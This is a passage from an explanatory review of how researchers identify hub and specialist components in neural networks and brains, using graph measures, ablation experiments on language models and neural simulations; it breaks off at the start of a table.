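Massive activations can create strong links too. Suppose two entries both have the value 100 at the first token and unrelated values with a standard deviation of 1 at the next 999. Their correlation is about 0.91, nearly all of it due to the first token. If several entries have such a spike, they will all look like hubs of the functional graph.

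### Links from ablations

To build a causal graph, the experimenter ablates component i and records how much each later component j changes. Each link has a direction and a sign. The effect can pass through other components, so a link from the first layer to the last doesn't mean that the last layer reads the ablated component's output directly.

Attribution graphs, such as the one for the image generator FLUX.1[schnell], estimate these effects from gradients. This avoids most of the ablations, but the estimates have the errors described earlier.

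Causal graphs also share the main weakness of single ablation. If a later component can get its signal from either of two duplicates, the graph has no link from either one to that component.

### Measures of a node's position

Once the graph exists, its links can be summarised in several ways. *Application of Graph Theory for Identifying Connectivity Patterns in Human Brain Networks*, a systematic review, describes counting links as the easiest way to detect hubs and lists several alternatives. In the formulas below, A_ij is 1 if nodes i and j have a link and 0 otherwise:

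| Measure | Formula for node i | High if the node |
|---|---|---|
| Degree | k_i = Σ_j A_ij | has many links |
| Strength | s_i = Σ_j \|W_ij\| | has large total weight on its links |
| Betweenness | Σ_{j≠k} n_jk(i) / n_jk | lies on many shortest paths |
| Eigenvector centrality | x_i = (1/λ) Σ_j A_ij x_j | has links to other high-scoring nodes |
| Within-module degree | z_i = (κ_i − mean κ) / sd κ | has more links inside its module than other members do |
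| Participation coefficient | P_i = 1 − Σ_s (k_is / k_i)² | spreads its links over many modules |

For betweenness, n_jk is the number of shortest paths from j to k, and n_jk(i) is the number of those paths that pass through i. In eigenvector centrality, λ is the largest eigenvalue of matrix A. Each node's score depends on its neighbours' scores, so the equations for all the nodes must be solved together. A module is a group of nodes with many links among themselves and few to the rest. κ_i is the number of links from i to other members of its own module, and k_is is the number of links from i to module s.

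Some of these measures also fail on dense graphs. If every pair of nodes has a direct link, that link is the shortest path, so no node lies between any others and every betweenness is zero. Eigenvector centrality fails in a graph of a single forward pass because the links only run forwards, so all the eigenvalues of A are zero and the formula would divide by zero. Ignoring the direction of the links avoids this, but the scores then no longer reflect which way information flows.

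The measures can also rank nodes differently. Varshney and colleagues compared degree with closeness, which is high for neurons that can reach all the others in few steps. In the gap-junction graph, many of the same neurons were at the top of both rankings, but the correlation between the rankings was only 0.036 across all 248 neurons in the graph's main connected part.

### Provincial and connector hubs

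Guimerà and Amaral (2005), in *Functional cartography of complex metabolic networks*, use the last two measures in the table to separate provincial hubs, which serve one module, from connector hubs, which join several. They first divide the graph into modules by searching for the division with the highest modularity:

M = Σ_s [ l_s / L − ( d_s / 2L )² ]

Here L is the total number of links, l_s is the number of links inside module s, and d_s is the sum of the degrees of its nodes. The first term is the share of all links that fall inside the module. The second is the share expected if links were placed without regard to the modules.

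The participation coefficient then measures how widely a node spreads its links. For a node with eight links, all in one module,

P = 1 − (8/8)² = 0

For a node with two links in each of four modules,

P = 1 − 4 · (2/8)² = 0.75

The highest possible participation coefficient, P, in a network with m modules is 1 − 1/m, as *Identification and Classification of Hubs in Brain Networks* notes for graphs with two and three modules. With four modules, the maximum is 0.75. A node with just four links, one to each module, reaches that maximum, so a high P does not by itself make a node a hub.

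Guimerà and Amaral count a node as a hub if its within-module degree z is at least 2.5, which means 2.5 standard deviations above the average for its module. They then classify hubs by the participation coefficient P, which measures how evenly a node's links are spread across modules. A hub is provincial if P is at most 0.30, a connector if P is between 0.30 and 0.75, and "kinless" if P is above 0.75. A kinless hub's links are spread so evenly that it hardly belongs to any module. They chose these cutoffs by judgement, and other researchers use different ones.

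Guimerà and Amaral applied the method to the metabolism of 12 organisms, with chemical substances as nodes and reactions as links. To estimate how much each role matters, they measured how often a substance with that role in one species was missing from another. Connector hubs were missing least often. Substances with few links that joined several modules were missing less often than provincial hubs, even though provincial hubs had more links.

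N-carbamoyl-L-aspartate, for example, takes part in only three reactions but connects a whole module to the core of metabolism. Guimerà and Amaral suggest that other pathways within a module can replace a provincial hub, while a connector may have no substitute. Survival across species is only indirect evidence that a node is needed, but this result is a reason not to rank nodes by degree alone.

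Both measures have known biases. The z-score is easiest to interpret if degrees follow a bell curve, but *A New Measure of Centrality for Brain Networks* points out that degrees in brain networks do not. *P* depends partly on the module a node is in, according to *Community detection in network neuroscience* (2020), which describes a correction for the module's connectivity and density.

### Hubs in a worm's nervous system

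In *Mesoscopic organization reveals the constraints governing Caenorhabditis elegans nervous system*, Pan, Sinha and Chatterjee (2009) applied the same method to the worm. They combined gap junctions and synapses in one graph, which had six modules. They lowered the cutoff for hubs from a z of 2.5 to 0.7, so 51 of the 279 neurons counted as hubs.

Of these 51 hubs, 23 were connector hubs. They included all the command interneurons, which control forward and backward movement, and 20 of the 23 belonged to known functional circuits. Biologists had identified those circuits largely by destroying single neurons and watching for abnormal behaviour, so the overlap is some evidence that connector hubs are needed. The other 28 were provincial hubs. Nine belonged to known circuits, and another 11 were motor neurons. Nine of those motor neurons are of a type that contributes to forward movement but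 was not essential for it in earlier experiments.

As a control, Pan and colleagues shuffled the connections while keeping each neuron's number of incoming and outgoing links. In one shuffled network, 49 neurons were connector or kinless hubs, but only 23 belonged to known circuits. The real pattern of connections therefore identifies circuit neurons better than the number of connections does. But most command interneurons still had many links within their modules after shuffling, so ranking neurons by their number of links would probably have found them too.

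Circuit membership is also a yes-or-no label that depends on which neurons and behaviours biologists chose to test. It can't show whether losing a connector hub does more damage than losing a provincial one.

The roles also depend on how the graph is divided into modules. A different algorithm divided the same graph into three modules instead of six, which lowers the highest possible P from 0.83 to 0.67. Using only synapses gave four modules, and using only gap junctions gave 15.

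### Causal hubs in models of single cells

*Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Kendiukhov, 2026) builds causal graphs of two transformers that process the gene activity of individual cells. The nodes are features learned by sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few features from a large set. The larger transformer, Geneformer, has 316 million weights and 18 layers, with 4,608 features per layer. Its tokens are genes instead of words.

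Kendiukhov chose 30 features in each of four layers and traced their effects in five steps:

1. Run the model on a cell and save the residual stream after every layer.
2. Set the source feature to zero and subtract its contribution from the stream.
3. Run the remaining layers on the altered stream.
4. Record the change in every feature of every later layer.
5. Repeat for 200 cells and compute, for each later feature, d = mean change / standard deviation of the change.

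A source feature is linked to a later feature if |d| is above 0.5 and the change has the same sign in more than 70% of cells. Tracing the 120 source features took 24,776 forward passes and 7.5 hours.

The largest hub was a feature in the first layer, layer 0, associated with the organisation of the Golgi apparatus, which processes proteins in the cell. Its out-degree, the number of later features it affected, was 8,028. The five largest hubs were all in layer 0, but features there also have the most later features to affect. The Golgi feature affected about 10% of the 78,336 features in the 17 later layers. A feature in layer 15 affected 3,257 of the 9,216 features in the last two layers, or 35%, so it would rank well above the Golgi feature if hubs were ranked by the share of later features they affected.

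The graph also changed with the input. With a second set of learned features, each source in layer 0 affected an average of 236 features in layer 5 when the model processed cells from a leukaemia cell line, and 75 when it processed cells from healthy tissues. A feature can therefore be a hub for one kind of input but not another.

Kendiukhov also compared the causal graph with a functional one, which links features that are active together more often than by chance. In the three layers compared, 91% to 95% of the features with an incoming causal link also had an incoming functional link. A random choice of features would have overlapped about as much, because 89% to 95% of all the features in those layers had an incoming functional link. Kendiukhov nevertheless takes the overlap as support for both methods. The two graphs had no source features in common, so their individual links can't be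 compared.

### Tracing every feature in a layer

The 30 features in each layer were those with the clearest biological meaning, and they might not be typical. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (Kendiukhov, 2026) therefore traced all 4,065 features in layer 5 of Geneformer that were active often enough to test. To keep the time to 17.7 hours, the study used 20 cells instead of 200 and measured effects in only three later layers.

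The analysis found 1,393,850 links. Features had a mean of 343 links and a median of 284, ranging from none for eight features to 2,138 for the largest hub. Eight of the top 20 hubs (40%) had no known biological meaning, so the earlier selection would have missed them. However, hubs were no less likely than other features to have a known meaning, since 46% of all features lacked one.

With only 20 cells, some links could be due to chance. If the changes had no consistent direction and followed a bell curve, about 4% of pairs would exceed the threshold for d, which is more than the 2.5% of the 56 million possible pairs that were linked. The earlier study used 200 cells, and chance would almost never produce such a d with that many. Its layer 5 features had an average of 191 links to layer 6 and 62 to layer 17. The new averages are similar, at 171 and 63, so chance probably doesn't explain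 most of the links.

Kendiukhov describes the distribution as heavy-tailed, meaning that a few features have far more links than most. He compares it to scale-free networks, in which the number of nodes with a given degree falls off as a power of that degree, but doesn't fit a power law to the data. Only 72 features, or 1.8%, had more than 1,000 links. The counts listed for the top 20 imply that these 72 had 6% to 7% of all the links. That is three to four times their share of the features, but the other features still had more than 90% of the links.

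Kendiukhov suggests that the model may be vulnerable to losing these hubs, but does not test this. Out-degree can't show whether it is, because it counts changes inside the model. A feature that changes 2,000 later features is a causal hub by definition, even if those changes cancel out before they reach the output.

The changes can also be very small, because d divides the average change by its variation, so a tiny change gets a high d if it is nearly the same in every cell. The threshold therefore selects for consistency more than for size, and a feature could have thousands of links without noticeably affecting any prediction. Kendiukhov also cites a companion study in which ablating attention heads and MLP layers in these models had no effect on their behaviour. To find out whether the output depends on a hub, an experimenter would have to ablate it, measure the model's predictions, and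 do the same for features with few links.

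## Whether hubs are the components a network needs

Researchers have removed correlation hubs from language models and wiring hubs from simulated nervous systems, and compared the damage with that from removing other components. Removing the hubs caused serious damage in most of these experiments. In one, though, removing any of the best-connected neurons had little effect, while four neurons with few connections were critical.

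### Hubs in the middle layer of a language model

Zheng and colleagues followed their correlation graphs with an ablation experiment. They averaged a layer's graphs over a large sample of web text and picked the 50 residual stream entries with the highest degree. In two small Qwen2.5 models, nearly 40 of the 50 were also hubs in the graph of every individual text, so the hubs hardly depend on the input.

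They then took the middle layer of five Qwen2.5 models, set 1% of its entries to zero at every token, and tested the models on MMLU. This meant about 9 entries out of 896 in the smallest model and 51 out of 5,120 in the largest. Zeroing random entries lowered accuracy by less than 1%, and zeroing the most active entries lowered it by at least 20%. Zeroing the hubs did the most harm in every model:

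| Model | Drop in MMLU accuracy, hubs zeroed | Intact score this implies if the model ended at 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 45.4% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 57.5% | 59% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 61.6% | 65% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.6% | 75% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.8% | 83% |

Zheng and colleagues don't say whether these drops are percentage points or shares of the intact score, but another of their results suggests that they are shares. When they removed the quarter of a middle layer with the lowest degree, the 1.5B model still scored just over 51%, a reported drop of 11.73%. Its intact score was therefore about 58% if the drops are shares, or 63% if they are points. Losing 57.5 points would leave it at about 5% or less, whereas losing 57.5% of its score would leave it at about 25%, the score expected from guessing. The last column of the table treats the drops as shares for all five models. The 75%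 this implies for the 7B model is close to the 75.7% that Ji and colleagues measured for the instruction-tuned version.

If this is right, all five models lost everything that MMLU measures. The drop then grows with model size only because the larger models started with higher scores, so it doesn't show that they depend more on their hubs. The failure also looks different from the one Ji and colleagues produced, where MMLU scores fell to zero. When a model scores 25%, either it still gives one of the four options as an answer or the scoring method assigns one, so unreadable answers can't be the whole explanation.

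When the 10% of entries with the lowest degree were removed, the 1.5B model lost only 2.86% of its accuracy. When 25% were removed, its accuracy stayed at 51%, compared with 30% when Wanda, the pruning score described earlier, chose the entries. But Wanda is a weak baseline, since its choice of 5% of rows did worse than a random choice in Eswar and colleagues' audit. A better control would remove random entries but spare the top hubs, because any method that spares those few might do well however it ranks the rest.

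Zheng and colleagues also fixed individual entries at values between −2 and 2, without selecting them by degree. Fixing one entry in the 0.5B model changed 3.57 times as many answers in science and technology as in social science. This is only weak evidence that the entry is a specialist, because they found it by searching for such differences and a changed answer isn't always worse.

### Many links or a very large activation

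Suppose every entry in a layer partly follows one shared signal and otherwise varies independently. If ρ_i is the correlation of entry i with that signal, then the link between entries i and j, and the degree of i as a sum of absolute correlations, are

r_ij = ρ_i · ρ_j

degree(i) = |ρ_i| · Σ_{j≠i} |ρ_j|

The sum is almost the same for every entry, so ranking entries by degree amounts to ranking them by how closely they follow the shared signal. The top hubs are then the entries that are easiest to predict from the others, so losing any one of them should normally be harmless. But zeroing the top 1% together removes a whole group of near-duplicates, which could do far more harm than the individual losses suggest.

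The shared signal may come from the first token, which Zheng and colleagues included in their correlations. As described earlier, massive activations there can make several entries look like hubs. Smaller spikes can have the same effect. If two otherwise unrelated entries both spike by 30 standard deviations at the first of 1,000 tokens, their correlation is about 0.47. If the hubs include the entries with massive activations, zeroing the hubs would erase those activations, and erasing them was enough to disable LLaMA2-7B. The hubs would then be critical because a few of them carry very large values, and their many links would be a side effect of those values. The stability of the hubs fits this explanation, since massive activations tend to stay in the same few entries whatever the text.

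The comparison with the most active entries is evidence against the idea that zeroing hubs does harm because it erases massive activations. Any ranking by average magnitude should put entries with massive activations near the top, so zeroing the most active 1% should have erased them too. That did less harm than zeroing the hubs, which seems to have done nearly twice as much damage in the 14B model. However, Zheng and colleagues don't say how they measured activation, and an average that kept the sign would put an entry with a huge negative value at the bottom of the ranking.

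An experimenter could test the explanation by zeroing the hubs at every token except those with massive activations. If the models still fell to chance, the massive activations couldn't be the reason. Zeroing only the hubs with massive activations would show how much of the drop those few hubs cause. Recomputing the correlations without the first token would show whether the same entries are still hubs.

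### Hubs in models that read images

He, Zhuo and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Graph Probing of Vision–Language Models*, repeated the experiment on InternVL3-1B and Qwen2.5-VL-3B, two models that answer questions about images. They recomputed the graph for each image and question and zeroed the 1% of entries with the highest degree. On both question sets, this lowered accuracy more than zeroing the most active entries or random ones. Zheng and colleagues found the same order of effects when LLaVA-1.5-7B was asked to count objects in a picture.

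He and colleagues report the ablation for each model's most sensitive layer, which was layer 11 in InternVL3-1B and layer 0 in Qwen2.5-VL-3B. The damage in a typical layer is presumably smaller. Massive activations appear after layer 0 in LLaMA2-7B. If they appear as late in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, something else must make its early hubs important.

One possible explanation is the difference between image and text tokens. An entry that is high on one kind and low on the other will correlate with every other entry that separates the two. He and colleagues found that the same hubs recurred more reliably when the graph covered both kinds of token than when it covered only one, as this explanation would predict, but they did not test it directly.

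They also overwrote one of the two entries with the strongest link, leaving the rest unchanged. Copying in the partner's values did little harm and sometimes raised accuracy slightly, which suggests that strongly linked entries can stand in for each other, as near-duplicates would. Random values did moderate harm. The partner's values with the sign reversed did the most harm, an example of what Li and Janson call spoofing.

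In a last experiment, He and colleagues scaled one hub in InternVL3-1B and five hubs in Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Even small increases or decreases in the values lowered performance substantially, and by similar amounts. They do not report scaling ordinary entries by the same factors, so it is unclear how unusual this sensitivity is.

### Groups of neurons that are active together

Correlated activity can also be used to find groups of neurons instead of hubs. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models*, borrowed a method from brain imaging called independent component analysis. It treats the recorded activity X as a mixture of independent signals S:

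X = A · S

The mixing matrix A gives each neuron's weight in each signal. The neurons whose weight in a given signal is above a threshold form a functional network. Here "neuron" means one output channel of an MLP block, and GPT-2 has 9,216 such neurons.

Liu and colleagues trained GPT-2 to sort news articles into topics, extracted ten networks and masked them one at a time:

| Masked | Neurons | Accuracy |
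|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 86.1% |
| Network 5 | 36 | 57.5% |
| Network 2 | 21 | 66.4% |
| Network 9 | 15 | 67.5% |
| Network 8 | 55 | 70.4% |
| Any one of the other six | 15 to 72 | 83.9% to 85.4% |
| All ten networks | under 2% of the total | 55.6% |
| Random neurons | 15% of the total | 84.9% |

Four of the ten networks are clearly critical for this task, and the random control shows that the damage doesn't come from the number of neurons removed. But belonging to a network of co-active neurons isn't enough to make a neuron important, since removing the largest network, which has 72 neurons, hardly affects the model's performance.

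The four critical networks may also owe their effect to the same few neurons. The sizes of the ten networks add up to 366 neurons, or 4% of the total, yet Liu and colleagues report that all ten together contain under 2%. If both figures describe the same networks, many neurons must belong to more than one. Masking all ten also lowered accuracy barely more than masking network 5 alone. Removing only the neurons that the critical networks share would show whether the rest matter.

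The damage depended on the task. In versions of GPT-2 trained for other tasks, masking all ten networks lowered accuracy at judging the sentiment of film reviews from 91.6% to 54.4%, which is close to chance with two possible answers. Masking them lowered accuracy at deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing only from 79.4% to 73.8%.

Liu and colleagues report more extreme results for larger models, but with weaker controls. Masking ten networks reduced Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's scores to zero or nearly zero on all seven datasets. Those scores are far below chance on several of the datasets, which again suggests that the model's answers were unusable. For ChatGLM3-6B, they give one example, an article that the model could still summarise after losing a random 15% of its neurons. It could also summarise the article without its largest network, which had 4,016 neurons, but produced only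 a fragment of text without a smaller network of 1,795 neurons.

### Critical neurons with few connections

The clearest case against treating connections as a sign of importance comes from a simulation of developing brain tissue. In *Clique of functional hubs orchestrates population bursts in developmentally regulated neural networks* (2014), Luccioli, Ben-Jacob and colleagues simulated 100 neurons that excite one another. The neurons usually fire independently, but occasionally nearly all of them fire together in a burst. The researchers deleted each neuron in turn and counted the bursts.

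Deleting any one of four neurons stopped the bursts during the period examined. Five other deletions reduced the frequency of bursts by about 30% to 40%. Each of the four critical neurons had fewer than 16 incoming and outgoing connections in total, while the average neuron had 23. Deleting the neurons with the most connections had no significant effect.

The critical neurons were hubs of a different graph, in which Luccioli and colleagues drew a functional link from one neuron to another if the first reliably fired before the second. Each critical neuron had between 83 and 90 outgoing links in this graph, far more than its direct connections could account for. This is because a neuron that fires early in each burst will precede almost every other neuron, including many it has no connection to. Three of the four critical neurons were among the four with the most outgoing functional links.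 The remaining neuron in that top four was not critical, so this measure identified critical neurons better, but still imperfectly.

These neurons mattered because of when and how easily they fired. Two of the four fire steadily even when isolated from the network, and a third is at the threshold for doing so. The four fire in a precise order that sets off a burst. Forcing a critical neuron to fire faster could also stop the bursts, presumably because it disturbed this order.

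The result depends on how Luccioli and colleagues built the network. To imitate a mixture of young and mature cells, they made neurons with many connections harder to excite, and they gave neurons with many incoming connections many outgoing ones as well. The first rule practically ensures that the most excitable neurons have few connections. Without either rule, no single deletion changed the burst frequency by more than 10% to 15%. A few critical neurons also appeared in all five other networks built with both rules, so the result isn't limited to one random wiring.

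They also deleted only one neuron at a time. The well-connected neurons might compensate for one another's loss, in which case losing several at once could do much more harm. The simulation shows that a network can have critical neurons with few connections, but its structural hubs may still be necessary as a group.

### Networks that depend on their best-connected neurons

Two other simulations removed groups of structural hubs and gave the opposite result. *The Role of Hub Neurons in Modulating Cortical Dynamics* (Gal, Amsalem and colleagues, 2021) used a detailed reconstruction of 0.3 cubic millimetres of rodent cortex, with 31,000 neurons and about 37 million synapses. Removing hubs strongly disrupted the network's small-world structure, in which most neurons can reach one another in a few steps, while removing random neurons had a negligible effect.

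This part of the result is nearly true by definition, because removing the neurons with the most connections removes the most short paths. The more informative finding is that removing hubs also changed the circuit's activity, both spontaneous and in response to input resembling a visual signal. Removing hubs in layer 5 of the cortex's six layers did the most harm, so a hub's location seems to matter as well as its number of connections.

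Removing a hub also removes its many synapses, so a comparison with removing random neurons can't separate the effect of the hub's position from the effect of losing those synapses. Jagdev, Bertram and Yu (2026), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Large-Scale Motif-Embedded Spiking Neuronal Networks*, therefore used a second control. They simulated 1,000 neurons, a few of which had far more connections than the rest, and removed the 7.5% of excitatory neurons with the highest degree. They compared this with removing the same number of random excitatory neurons, and with keeping every neuron but cutting as many random synapses as were lost with the hubs.

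To test how well the network passes on a signal, they stimulated 20 neurons for 25 milliseconds and recorded the average firing rate of the whole network. They also measured the coherence of its activity without a stimulus, meaning how regular and synchronised the firing was under random noise:

| Removed | Peak response to the stimulus (spikes per second) | Peak coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | about 50 | about 20 |
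| Random neurons | slightly lower | about 17 |
| Random synapses | about 38 | about 13 |
| Hubs | about 10 | about 11 |

The hubs contribute more to signal transmission than their share of synapses would explain. Removing them lowered the peak response by 40 spikes per second, while cutting random synapses lowered it by 12. Without the hubs, the response also peaked after 100 milliseconds, twice as late as in the intact network.

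The evidence for coherence is much weaker. Cutting random synapses lowered it by 7 and removing the hubs lowered it by 9, so the number of synapses lost accounts for most of the drop. Jagdev and colleagues report no significance test for the ablations, and the remaining difference of 2 may be partly noise. Neither control matches the hub removal in both the number of neurons and the number of synapses lost. Removing random neurons until as many synapses were lost would also be a useful comparison, though it would remove many more neurons.

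The effect of removing hubs also depends on the state of the network. *Dynamical Mechanism Underlying Scale-Free Network Reorganization in Low Acetylcholine States* describes simulations in which the strength of a slow potassium current determines how neurons respond to input. With almost none of this current, removing the hubs changed almost nothing, because the neurons were already uncoordinated. With more of it, removing the hubs made the order in which neurons fired much less stable, but the neurons could still burst together. Measuring only whether they fired together would therefore have shown a much smaller effect.

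### When links should predict damage

The simulations' results differ partly because their hubs have different properties. In Luccioli and colleagues' network, neurons with many connections are hard to excite, so they often send few signals. Jagdev and colleagues set excitability independently of how many connections a neuron has, so their hubs fire as readily as other neurons and reach many more of them. They also removed many hubs at once, which left fewer neurons to take over.

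As a rough estimate, the damage from removing component i is

damage(i) ≈ Σ_j e_ij · g_j

where e_ij is how much component j changes when i is missing, after its other inputs have made up for what they can, and g_j is how much the output depends on j. Degree only counts the components on the other end of the links. It predicts damage well if the links carry similar amounts of signal, if the receiving components can't get that signal elsewhere, and if the output depends on them about equally.

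In a hypothetical network, neuron A sends its signal to 100 others and neuron B sends its signal to five. Each of the 100 gets the same signal from nine other sources of equal strength, while the five get input only from B. A receiving neuron works normally as long as it gets at least half its usual input. Removing A stops none of its 100 neurons, because each loses only 10% of its input, but removing B stops all five. B is therefore more critical, although A has more connections. If A had no duplicates, removing it would stop all 100 neurons, and ranking the two by degree (their number of connections) would correctly put A first.

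Degree should also predict damage when signals have to pass through the hubs to reach the output, for example when hubs are the only link between parts of a network. But a component with few links can be just as critical in that position, as Guimerà and Amaral suggest for their low-degree connectors.

Transformers largely avoid this kind of bottleneck for heads and MLP neurons because the residual stream carries information past them. A head can link to every later layer without being the only route. But information stored in an entry of the stream has no way around that entry, so zeroing it in the middle layer erases whatever the earlier layers stored there, at every token, for all later layers. There is therefore more reason to expect critical components among the hubs of the residual stream, where Zheng and colleagues and He and colleagues looked, than among heads or MLP neurons with many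 links. Having no way around an entry isn't enough to make it critical, though, since zeroing a random 1% of the entries did almost nothing.

Removing Zheng and colleagues' hubs one at a time, then in growing groups, would help show what makes them critical. If the hubs are near-duplicates, removing them should do no harm until most of the group is gone. If a massive activation is responsible, removing one or two hubs should reduce the model's performance to chance, and removing the others should do no more damage than removing random entries.

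## Specialists and what their removal damages

Most researchers look for specialists by recording activity, so they find response selectivity. How well this predicts causal selectivity depends a good deal on how they measure each.

### What a component responds to

The class selectivity index comes from work on image classifiers, where every image belongs to one class. It compares a neuron's average activation on its favourite class, μ_max, with its average over all the other classes, μ_rest:

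selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

If activations can't be negative, the index runs from 0, for a neuron that responds equally to every class, to 1, for a neuron that responds to only one. A neuron whose activation averages 4 on cats and 0.5 on everything else scores 3.5 / 4.5, or about 0.78. A neuron that averages 0.04 and 0.005 gets the same score, although its activations may be too small to affect anything.

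For language models, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, introduced language activation probability entropy, or LAPE. It ignores the size of an activation and counts only how often it is above zero. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) sets out the calculation for one neuron:

P_k = share of tokens in language k on which the activation is above zero

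p_k = P_k / Σ_m P_m

LAPE = − Σ_k p_k · log p_k

Suppose a neuron is active on 27% of French tokens and on 1% of tokens in each of three other languages. Dividing each rate by their sum gives French a share of 0.9 and the others 0.033 each. The entropy of these shares, the LAPE, is 0.43. Equal activity in all four languages would give 1.39, so a low score indicates a specialist. Tang and colleagues kept the 1% of neurons with the lowest scores. They also required an activation probability above the 95th percentile to exclude neurons that rarely fire, according to *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025). A neuron can meet these criteria for two or three languages and count as specific to each.

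Neuroscientists find the brain's language areas with a localizer, a pair of conditions that differ in the function of interest. They typically scan people reading sentences and lists of made-up words, then keep the regions that respond more to the sentences. The same contrast gives every neuron i in a language model a score:

t_i = (mean of a_i on sentences − mean of a_i on made-up words) / standard error of the difference

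In 2025, AlKhamissi and colleagues applied this method to language models, where the highest-scoring neurons form the model's "language network". *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* reports that their neurons were necessary for language tasks, but that the method gave mixed results for reasoning. A localizer depends heavily on its control condition. Sentences differ from made-up words in grammar, meaning and familiarity, so a high score doesn't identify which of these a neuron responds to.

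### What its removal damages

Causal selectivity compares two amounts of damage from the same ablation:

causal selectivity = damage on the target task / average damage on the other tasks

A ratio of 1 means no preference. As with the ecologists' community importance index, a high ratio means little if the damage is tiny. Removing S, the French specialist in the invented example at the start, lowered the French score by 35 points and left the arithmetic score unchanged, so its ratio has no finite value.

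Even large and selective damage has another possible explanation, which is that French is easier to disrupt than arithmetic and almost any removal would harm it first. To rule this out, an experimenter looks for a double dissociation, meaning a second component with the opposite effect. T is a new invented component:

| Component removed | Arithmetic | French |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 90% |
| S | 90% | 55% |
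| T | 50% | 89% |

If French were simply more fragile, removing T should have harmed it at least as much as arithmetic. Neuropsychologists use the same reasoning to compare patients with different brain injuries. A double dissociation shows that each task depends on something the other does not need. The tasks may still share other components, such as the invented keystone K, whose removal ruins both.

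### Cat neurons

Neurons that respond only to pictures of cats attracted a lot of attention in early work on image classifiers. *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion* (Morcos and Barrett, 2018) describes experiments testing whether networks rely on such neurons. The researchers deleted neurons and measured the drop in classification performance. A neuron's selectivity had little relationship to the damage from deleting it, so cat neurons were no more important than neurons with no obvious preference. Deleting groups of neurons did less harm to networks that could classify new images than to networks that had memorised their training images.

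Zhou, Sun and colleagues repeated the test later in 2018 in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, but also measured accuracy on each class. Removing a single unit hardly changed overall accuracy but could greatly reduce accuracy on particular classes. A unit's selectivity predicted the drop in overall accuracy poorly, as Morcos and his colleagues had found, but predicted the drop on individual classes well.

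Both results can be true because damage to a single class has little effect on overall accuracy when there are many classes. Take a classifier with 1,000 classes and equally many test images in each. If removing a neuron lowers accuracy on cats from 80% to 40%, overall accuracy falls by 40 / 1,000, or 0.04 points. Removing a neuron that lowers accuracy by just one point on every class does 25 times as much overall damage. A specialist in one class therefore never counts as critical when measured by overall accuracy, however much the network depends on it for that class.

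Dilution explains less when there are few classes. With ten classes, losing one entirely could lower overall accuracy by up to 10 percentage points, which would be easy to see. If deleting a selective neuron does no visible harm in such a network, other neurons probably carry the same information.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, changed the selectivity of whole networks instead of deleting neurons. They added a term to the training loss:

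total loss = classification loss − α · average selectivity

Leavitt and Morcos trained networks with a parameter, α, that rewards selectivity when positive and discourages it when negative. Discouraging selectivity improved one network's test accuracy by over 2%, and another network lost only about 2% when its selectivity fell nearly to zero. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in every network they tried. Networks can therefore classify images well with hardly any selective neurons. This doesn't show that an ordinary network could do without the selective neurons it has, because these networks learned to work without them during training.

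An experiment on attention heads seems to contradict all this. In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita and colleagues (2019) identified heads with a recognisable function in transformers that translate text, such as attending to the neighbouring word or to rare words, or following a grammatical relation. They then trained the model to switch off as many heads as possible, and the heads with recognisable functions were the last to be switched off. In one model, removing 38 of the 48 heads that read the source text lowered the BLEU score, which measures translation quality from 0 to 100, by only 0.15.

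But most of these heads specialise in an operation rather than a kind of input. Nearly every sentence has neighbouring words and grammatical relations, so a head that tracks them is almost always useful, while a cat neuron is useful only for cats. "Specialised" therefore means something different in the two experiments. The model also kept training as it lost heads, so the result shows which heads were hardest to replace, not how much damage each removal would have done at the start.

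### Forty-six tasks in six language models

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* is the largest test of causal selectivity. Han and colleagues asked whether language models separate abilities that the human brain separates. They chose 46 tasks in four domains: eight on language, 20 on formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), nine on reasoning about physical objects and nine on reasoning about people. They tested six models from the Mistral, Qwen, OLMo and Llama families, with 24 to 123 billion weights.

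Each task consists of pairs of prompts that differ slightly but have different answers. For instance, "The keys on the table" should continue with "are", and "The key on the table" with "is". Han and colleagues used attribution patching on these pairs to estimate how much each MLP neuron contributes to the right answer, and kept the top 0.1% of the neurons with a positive score. This left 1,311 to 2,523 neurons per task, depending on the model.

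They then ablated the neurons chosen for one task while the model worked on another, for all 2,070 combinations of two different tasks. The replacement values came from the other prompt in the pair. If the model was solving 132 − 129, for example, the ablated neurons had the activations they would have had for 130 − 129. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 points when the two tasks belonged to the same domain, and by 2.5 points when they did not:

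| Domain of the ablated neurons | Drop on other tasks in the domain (points) | Drop in other domains | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.46 | 44.3 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.01 | 10.6 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.14 | 3.9 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 1.99 | 4.0 |

The overall average mostly reflects formal reasoning, which accounts for 380 of the 580 same-domain combinations. Giving each domain equal weight lowers the two averages to 19.1 and 2.4 points. The difference for social reasoning is not statistically significant (p = 0.074).

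Language and reasoning show a clear double dissociation. Ablating language neurons barely affected the other domains, and ablating neurons from the other domains lowered language scores by only 0.38 points. Han and colleagues also asked Qwen2.5-32B about a rubber band left in a hot car. With its language neurons zeroed, the model made grammatical mistakes but got the physics right, while zeroing its physical-reasoning neurons left it writing grammatical sentences with wrong conclusions. For this example they zeroed the top 5% of neurons, a much larger share than in the results above. The example makes the separation look cleaner than it was in the main experiment, where ablating that many neurons caused an average of 16.6 points of damage in other domains and brought the ratio down to 2.6.

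The pattern also survived a change of ablation rule, though the size of the damage did not. Han and colleagues tested this in Qwen2.5-32B:

| Domain | Value from the other prompt | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
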